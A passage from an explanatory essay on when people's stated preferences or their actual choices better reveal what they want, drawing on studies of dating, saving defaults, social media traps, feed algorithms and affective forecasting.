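Even that may be too high, because participants described their own partners and may have seen the qualities they hoped for. Zhao and colleagues also tested overall matching scores like these by pairing preferences with the wrong qualities, such as a preference for intelligence with ratings of someone's face. They concluded that the scores' apparent success in their own data was a statistical artefact.

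But people don't seem simply to rewrite their ideals to suit whoever they end up with. In a separate American sample, 189 people described their ideal partner while single and had a partner about three and a half months later. Their earlier ideals predicted how they felt about the new partner, with an effect of 0.24. Among 687 people who stayed single, earlier ideals barely predicted how they felt about the person they most wanted, and Eastwick and colleagues can't fully explain why.

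They also ranked the 35 qualities twice, first by how much people said they wanted each one, and then by how strongly it predicted their feelings. Here are eight of them:

| Quality | Rank by what people said | Rank by what predicted their feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 2 |
| Supportive | 3 | 3 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
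| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |

People ranked loyalty and support accurately but physical attractiveness too low. Women ranked being attractive, being sexy and having a nice body about 13 places too low on average, and men about six. Women also ranked ambition, financial security and a good job about four places too high, while men ranked them about four places too low.

These rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare ratings rather than choices. Someone may find their partner sexy because they are in love, rather than the reverse. Some single participants had presumably never slept with the person they rated as a lover, so they were guessing.

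### Four reasons for a gap

When what people say differs from what they do, there are at least four possible causes, and each has its own remedy.

- People may want to look good. The remedy is to let them answer in a way that nobody can trace to them.
- They may not know what they will want. The remedy is to let them try it first, or to work out their preferences from many past choices.
- The question may be unrealistic, because it leaves out the price, the effort or the mood people will be in. The remedy is to use real stakes and to ask at the moment of choice.
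- Something may stop them from acting. The remedy is to remove the obstacle and see whether they act.

Only the first two support the idea that hidden motives guide people, and not knowing supports it only if people are unaware of a motive. Someone who has never tasted durian can be wrong about whether they will like it without hiding anything from anyone.

Asking people how certain they are removes much of the gap between what they say they would pay and what they actually pay. This suggests that many are guessing, since people who exaggerate to look generous could exaggerate their certainty too. It isn't conclusive, because the question may also give them a graceful way to back down. Telling people that their answers have consequences also narrows the gap, which suggests that the question is otherwise too unrealistic. People have little reason to think hard about money they will never have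 to spend.

Eastwick and Finkel checked whether one obstacle, the expectation of rejection, made speed-dating students who wanted attractive partners lose interest in anyone more attractive than themselves. They found no sign that it did, and think the students either didn't know what attracted them or had stated their preferences while calm but chose while excited. Obstacles matter more when acting takes weeks of effort, which may be one reason that a change in people's intentions produces a change in behaviour only about half as large.

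### When nobody can tell who said what

Researchers can estimate how much people change their answers to look good by varying who will see the answers. Christopher Leggett and colleagues (2003) asked visitors to Fort Sumter, a historic site in South Carolina, what they would pay to visit. People interviewed face to face gave figures 23 to 29 percent higher than people who filled in a form themselves. If visitors would really pay $10 but tell an interviewer $20, they would write about $16 on a form, so privacy would remove only about $4 of the $10 gap.

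Admitting that looks matter is more embarrassing. Thomas Hadjistavropoulos and Myles Genest (1994) showed women students photographs and personality descriptions of men, and asked how much each had influenced their interest in dating the men. Women who believed they were attached to a lie detector said looks had influenced them more than the other women did. So some women who play down looks probably know that looks influence them more than they say, although this was a single small study.

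The list experiment hides people's answers more thoroughly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second's is 2.4, about 30 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which people did. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) compared three decades of such experiments with direct questions. The two methods usually differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects hardly at all.

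Ten points is still a lot if few people admit to something directly. Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Ericson (2017) used a similar method online, where people were already anonymous, and found that respondents were 67 percent more likely to express disapproval of an openly gay manager than when asked directly.

A choice reveals a preference, but it can be as much a performance as an answer to a survey. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) sent fund-raisers door to door in the suburbs of Chicago. Some households first received a flyer that gave the time of the visit and had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. The flyer reduced giving by 28 to 42 percent, mostly by cutting small donations, so some people who gave without that option had apparently done so because it was awkward to refuse. Most of the giving remained, which is some evidence against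 the view that charity is all about reputation, but the remaining donors still faced a fund-raiser and so weren't giving in secret.

### What would show that answers are mostly for show

Researchers could test whether stated preferences are mostly for show by asking people what they would pay for a product, or whom they would like to date, either in front of others or in secret, and then letting them choose in secret. If the secret answers matched the choices and the public ones didn't, the claim would hold. It would be doubtful if both sets of answers differed from the choices by about the same amount, and if letting people try the product or the date first made their answers match their choices. It would be false if people's public answers predicted their secret choices even when their audience disapproved of those answers.

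The studies of money count against the claim, because answering in private seems to make less difference than being asked a realistic question. The evidence on partners is less clear. Women's answers about looks seem to depend on whether they think a flattering answer would be found out, but people can also be sincerely wrong about which of a dozen strangers they will like.

People who have sincerely deceived themselves would give the same flattering answer in private, so none of these methods would expose them. To detect such self-deception, researchers would have to vary the audience before people form their opinions. They could tell half the participants that they will later have to impress someone who admires thrift, and tell the other half that the person will admire generosity, then ask everyone in private how much they would give to charity. If the second group named much larger sums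 than the first but gave no more when nobody could find out, their answers would be for show, even though they believed what they said.

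## When words and choices conflict, which is the better guide?

When people turn down something they said they wanted, as Duolingo's users did, either what they said or what they chose may be mistaken. If they should have chosen differently, it makes little sense to correct their answers to match their choices.

### What economists infer from a choice

Economists work out someone's revealed preferences by looking for a fixed ranking of options that would explain all their choices. Someone who buys an apple when a pear costs the same reveals that they prefer apples. If they buy the pear the next day at the same prices, a fixed ranking can explain both purchases only if they like the two equally.

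Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent a person's true interests. Economists usually assume that the two are the same, which is reasonable when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but less so when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a fund that spreads money across many companies. Her choice may therefore reflect a mistake about risk rather than a preference for it.

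Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make choices less trustworthy:

- people passively accept whatever happens if they do nothing;
- the options are complicated;
- people have little experience of the results;
- someone is marketing one of the options to them;
- the costs and benefits come at different times.

All five apply to the Chinese learner. Opening the app has become routine, and comparing ways to learn a language takes work. The learner has never learned Chinese before, the company wants them to keep using the app, and the effort comes years before the conversation. So seven hundred evenings with the app are weaker evidence of what the learner wants than choosing chocolate ice cream seven hundred times would be.

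### Forty percent or ninety percent?

Retirement saving is the best-known case of passive choice. Many American employers offer a savings plan and add money to what workers put in. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default, which is what happens to new employees who do nothing. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 percent had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled everyone who didn't object, between 86 and 96 percent were in the plan. The new default presumably hadn't changed employees' tastes, but it had changed what most of them "revealed" through their choices.

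In a lecture, Laibson (2010), who co-wrote that paper, gave figures for a typical firm. After a year, 40 percent of workers had joined if they had to sign up, 70 percent if the firm required them to choose, and 90 percent if it enrolled them automatically. He asked which figure shows the real preference.

Some arithmetic gives a partial answer. Suppose the same kinds of people work under each system. Then 40 percent join even when they have to sign up, 10 percent stay out even when they have to object, and the other 50 percent stay wherever the firm puts them. When the firm makes everyone choose, 70 percent join. If the first two groups don't change their minds, the additional 30 percent must come from the passive workers. So about three in five passive workers want to save once they have to decide, which means neither default suits all of them. This estimate is uncertain, because being made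 to choose might also push some people into a hasty decision.

What workers say about saving is probably a better guide to what they want than their inaction, even though it predicts their behaviour badly. At one company, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. However, when firms make workers choose whether to save, more of them save, which fits the surveyed workers' view that they were saving too little.

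### Monday's plan and Saturday's choice

Timing can make a person's choices contradict each other even when the person knows all the facts. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with someone who counts everything in the future at half its value. Suppose the learner discounts the future this way, and an hour with a tutor takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings benefits worth 6 later.

- On Monday, when they think about a lesson on Saturday, both the effort and the benefits are in the future. The lesson is worth −(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1, so they book it.
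- On Saturday, the effort is immediate and counts in full. The lesson is now worth −4 + (½ × 6) = −1, so they cancel.

The learner would reveal a preference for the lesson if the tutor required a non-refundable payment on Monday, and a preference against it if the tutor let people pay on the day. Beshears and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences are not a reliable guide in such cases. An apparent conflict between words and choices may also be a conflict between an earlier choice and a later one. A learner who says "I want to speak Chinese" may be accurately reporting what they would choose on a Monday.

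### When everyone chooses what nobody wants

Other people can also distort choices. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, retells arguments from a 2006 book by Tom Slee. A man falls down a remote well, and his friend offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. Paying reveals that he would rather lose a million dollars than die, but he would much rather have been thrown the rope for free.

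Slee's subtler example comes from the economist George Akerlof. Buyers would pay $14,000 for a reliable used car and $10,000 for an unreliable one, but can't tell them apart. If a car is equally likely to be either, a buyer might offer $12,000. Owners of reliable cars want at least $14,000, so only unreliable cars are left for sale. A woman who wants a reliable car and would pay $14,000 for it therefore sensibly buys an unreliable one. Stafford mentions that the economist Alex Tabarrok attacked the book, and takes his complaint to be that Slee omits much of what economists know about how people avoid such problems. A warranty, for instance, might make this sale possible.

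To find out whether social media trap people in a similar way, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would need, or would give up, under three arrangements, and told them that their answers could determine real payments. These are the average answers of people who used each platform:

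| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves after researchers offer other participants money to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, these students valued the platforms highly. Yet 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave together. According to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, the most common reason these users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Students who didn't use the platforms would have paid even more to be rid of them. Maps apps, which have no social side, produced no such trap.

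The students may not have taken the offer fully seriously. The researchers promised a mass deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram. But those who thought it more likely were more willing to pay, which suggests that doubt wasn't inflating the result. About half of those who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did take part may have been unusually tired of social media. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than would have paid for a shared four-week break, so some may have wanted only time away from it.

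The study shows that opening TikTok reveals a preference for being there while one's friends are, and that researchers have to offer a different choice to learn whether people want TikTok to exist. It doesn't show that words are a better guide than choices, because the students made these offers with money at stake. The learner may be in a similar small trap. If all their friends compare streaks, each of them could dread being the first to stop but be relieved if all the streaks ended on the same night.

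### A third of the time on social media

Even without pressure from friends, people may use social media more than they want to. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers let some participants set daily limits that would lock an app once time ran out. The limits were optional, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks of the experiment. Having the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Separately, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, and still 12 minutes a day less in the second three-week period after the payments stopped. So using the apps less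 seems to make it easier to keep using them less.

Allcott and colleagues used these results in a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits account directly for only 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from the model's assumption about how habits build up, so the estimate is less certain than the experimental results. The sample was also unrepresentative, and the pandemic had just begun. They argue that their estimate is probably conservative, because it rises when they adjust the sample to resemble the American population.

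People weren't simply ignorant of their own behaviour, since those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4 percent. Participants expected to spend longer on the apps than they thought ideal, and many accepted limits to help them avoid it. This counts against the Cynic's view that regret is for show, because the limits were on people's own phones and made a real difference to what they did.

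People can use an app too much and still be better off with it. In their 2026 summary, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American users, and cite estimates that a single platform provides between $50 billion and over $300 billion in benefits. But Bursztyn and colleagues object to estimates based on how much someone would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. In their own study, TikTok appeared valuable by that measure even to users who would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave it.

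### How longer visits can do less good

Companies that run these platforms usually treat time spent as a sign of what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these companies to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to bring more.

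In their model, a visit to a platform has two phases. At first the user is interested, and each post brings some value, *v*, but uses time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. Then the user has had enough, but may carry on because each post tempts them to look at the next. Let *q* be the chance that interest survives a given post, and *p* the chance that a post tempts the user onwards. On average:

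posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so the user stays interested for ten posts and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the posts become harder to resist but no better.

| Chance that a post tempts the user onwards | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
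| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 29 posts and leave the user 9 worse off, so a user who foresees this stays away. The company would see use climb steadily and then collapse, which may be why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Suppose the company improves its posts instead, so that the user stays interested for 14 of them and none is hard to resist. The user again views 14 posts, as in the third row, but the benefit is 14 instead of 6. Someone who sees only how long visits last can't tell these two cases apart, even if they want to make users happy.

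Kleinberg and colleagues find that if the more tempting posts are also more enjoyable, the benefit to the user can rise for a while before it falls as posts become more tempting. We can't use their model to decide whether to side with the part of the user that wants to stop, because they assume that this part's preferences are the real ones.

### What people said they wanted to see

A company could instead ask people which posts they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts from Twitter's algorithm, which chose posts mainly by predicting what the person would react to or linger over, and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They then asked whether the person wanted to see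 more posts like each one.

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts the algorithm selected. But they liked its political selections less than the newest political posts, and its selections were angrier and more hostile to the other political side.

The researchers then took each person's roughly twenty posts and picked the ten that the person most wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's considered wishes may therefore be calmer than their reactions but no more open-minded. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, they avoided the extra one-sidedness, but this added a goal that users hadn't stated. With only about twenty posts to choose from, there may also have been few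 polite ones from the other side.

Some choices match what people say they value better than others do. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about values such as tradition and caring for others. The accounts people followed tended to express their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the posts the algorithm promoted tended to go slightly against them (−0.15). The posts people liked or reposted also fitted their values, but those they replied to hardly did, perhaps because people reply to things that annoy them. X's algorithm has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The figures on likes and replies come from only 149 people, and the researchers haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch between users'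 values and the promoted posts. If they are right, though, a company that wants to learn from behaviour should give more weight to deliberate acts, such as following an account, than to quick reactions.

### How well people predict their feelings

People usually have to guess how they will feel when they get something in order to say whether they want it. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, argue that people often overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them, which they call the impact bias. People concentrate on the event and overlook the other things that will occupy them, and they don't foresee how quickly they will come to terms with bad news.

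People predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025). They make more mistakes about how strong the feeling will be, but some of these apparent mistakes may come from the questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues suggest in *Accuracy and artifact* (2012) that people misunderstand what they are being asked. Suppose a researcher asks a football fan how she will feel a week after her team loses a final. She says "miserable", meaning when she thinks about the match. A week after the loss, the researcher asks how she feels in general, and she says "fine". Her prediction looks wrong, although both answers may be correct.

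Wilson and Gilbert answered in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that their critics had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern held after they made the changes Wilson and Gilbert had asked for. The later *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* also complicates the original claim, noting that in some studies people's predictions are accurate or too low.

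For someone making a decision, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Levine's group thinks people can predict how they will feel about an event, and *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that they are less accurate about how they will feel in general. But someone deciding whether to spend years learning Chinese needs to know how they will feel in general, not just how proud they will feel when they think about their Chinese.

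Natural selection might even have favoured such errors. Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (2010) presents a mathematical model in which feelings can be only so strong and people confuse options that feel nearly alike. Feelings therefore guide choices better if they are most sensitive to the outcomes a person is likely to face next, which means readjusting them after each success or failure. But a person who foresaw the readjustment might not bother to pursue the success. In the model, people therefore reproduce most successfully if they expect lasting satisfaction but don't get it. The model shows only that selection could have worked this way. If it did, neither the expectation nor the later feeling evolved to measure how good the person's life is.

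These errors affect choices as much as words, because people also buy things based on how they expect to feel. In *Miswanting*, Sunstein (2026) uses the term to mean wanting things that won't help us much, or not wanting things that would. He blames missing information, poor self-control and limited attention, among other causes. His deepest worry is that people adapt their desires to what is available. People who have always breathed dirty air may be willing to pay little for clean air because they are used to the pollution or would rather not think about the danger. Their survey answers would match their spending, so words and choices can agree and still both be poor guides.

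### Three ways to break the tie

Neither words nor choices are always the better guide, so we need further evidence about which to believe. One possible source is whether people will restrict their own future choices, for example by paying for an app that locks them out. Economists call such a restriction a commitment device. Someone who pays for one has backed their words with a choice, which is what sceptics usually ask for. Allcott and colleagues' participants gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to limits of this kind.

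But people sometimes accept commitments for poor reasons. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members some contracts that rewarded them only if they exercised more and others only if they exercised less. About half of those who took the first kind also took the second, so many must have been confused or trying to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues answer that their participants kept their limits for twelve weeks, and that people who reported more trouble with self-control used them more. Even a sincere commitment, though, shows only what a person wants in advance. Someone with an eating disorder might pay for a lock on the fridge, and people who don't foresee temptation won't pay for protection from it.

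Another possible guide is how people feel about the result later. The case against social media is weaker by this test. The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use it less reported fewer signs of addiction and better concentration, but no clear change in happiness or satisfaction with life. They may have cared more about the time than about feeling happier. Later satisfaction is a biased measure too, because people get used to most outcomes and find reasons to approve of what they did. They also never see how the alternative would have turned out.

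Randomising the decision can provide the missing comparison. Steven Levitt (2021) invited people who couldn't decide on a change, such as leaving a job, to toss a coin on a website. Those whose coin came up for the change were more likely to make it, and on average were happier six months later. But the participants were undecided volunteers, and many didn't answer the later survey.

The remaining possible guide is what people choose once they are fully informed, but telling people something may not inform them. Beshears and colleagues describe workers who were missing out on their employer's contributions to the savings plan. Researchers explained this to them in a two-page survey, and they still didn't join. Some were over 59½ and could have withdrawn the money without penalty, so it is hard to believe they had weighed the offer and decided they didn't want the money. People learn better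 from experience. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as people who have had their cards for years. But people can't practise a decision they make only once, and experience can change what they want as well as what they know.

### Trying all three on the learner

On a Monday, a researcher could separately offer the learner two contracts, one under which they lose $50 if they miss Saturday's lesson with a tutor and one under which they lose $50 if they attend. A learner who accepts the first and refuses the second wants, at least on that Monday, to attend the lesson. If they accept both, we learn very little about whether they want to attend.

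The researcher could show the learner the State Department's figure, then pay for a month with the tutor and a month with only the app. Afterwards the learner would choose between the two without their friends knowing. This choice deserves more weight than the contract, because on that first Monday the learner had never tried a lesson and may have expected the embarrassment to last much longer than it does. Six months later the researcher would ask whether they were glad of their choice. Ideally, some learners who couldn't decide would have let a coin choose for them, so the researcher could compare the two groups.

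If the learner accepts the contract, chooses the tutor and is glad of it, their words were the better guide, and their evenings with the app were mostly habit. Their choices were the better guide if they refuse the contract, go back to the app and are still content with it.

The tests may also disagree. The learner might sign the contract, go to every lesson, return to the app after the trial, and feel a little sorry about it six months later. Beshears and colleagues think governments should advise people only when several measures of their interests agree, and should leave them free to ignore the advice. Sunstein thinks governments should look directly at what improves people's lives when their choices seem mistaken. Beshears and colleagues' caution seems right for this learner, because an outsider who pushed the learner towards the tutor would be relying on what the learner wanted before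 trying tutoring.
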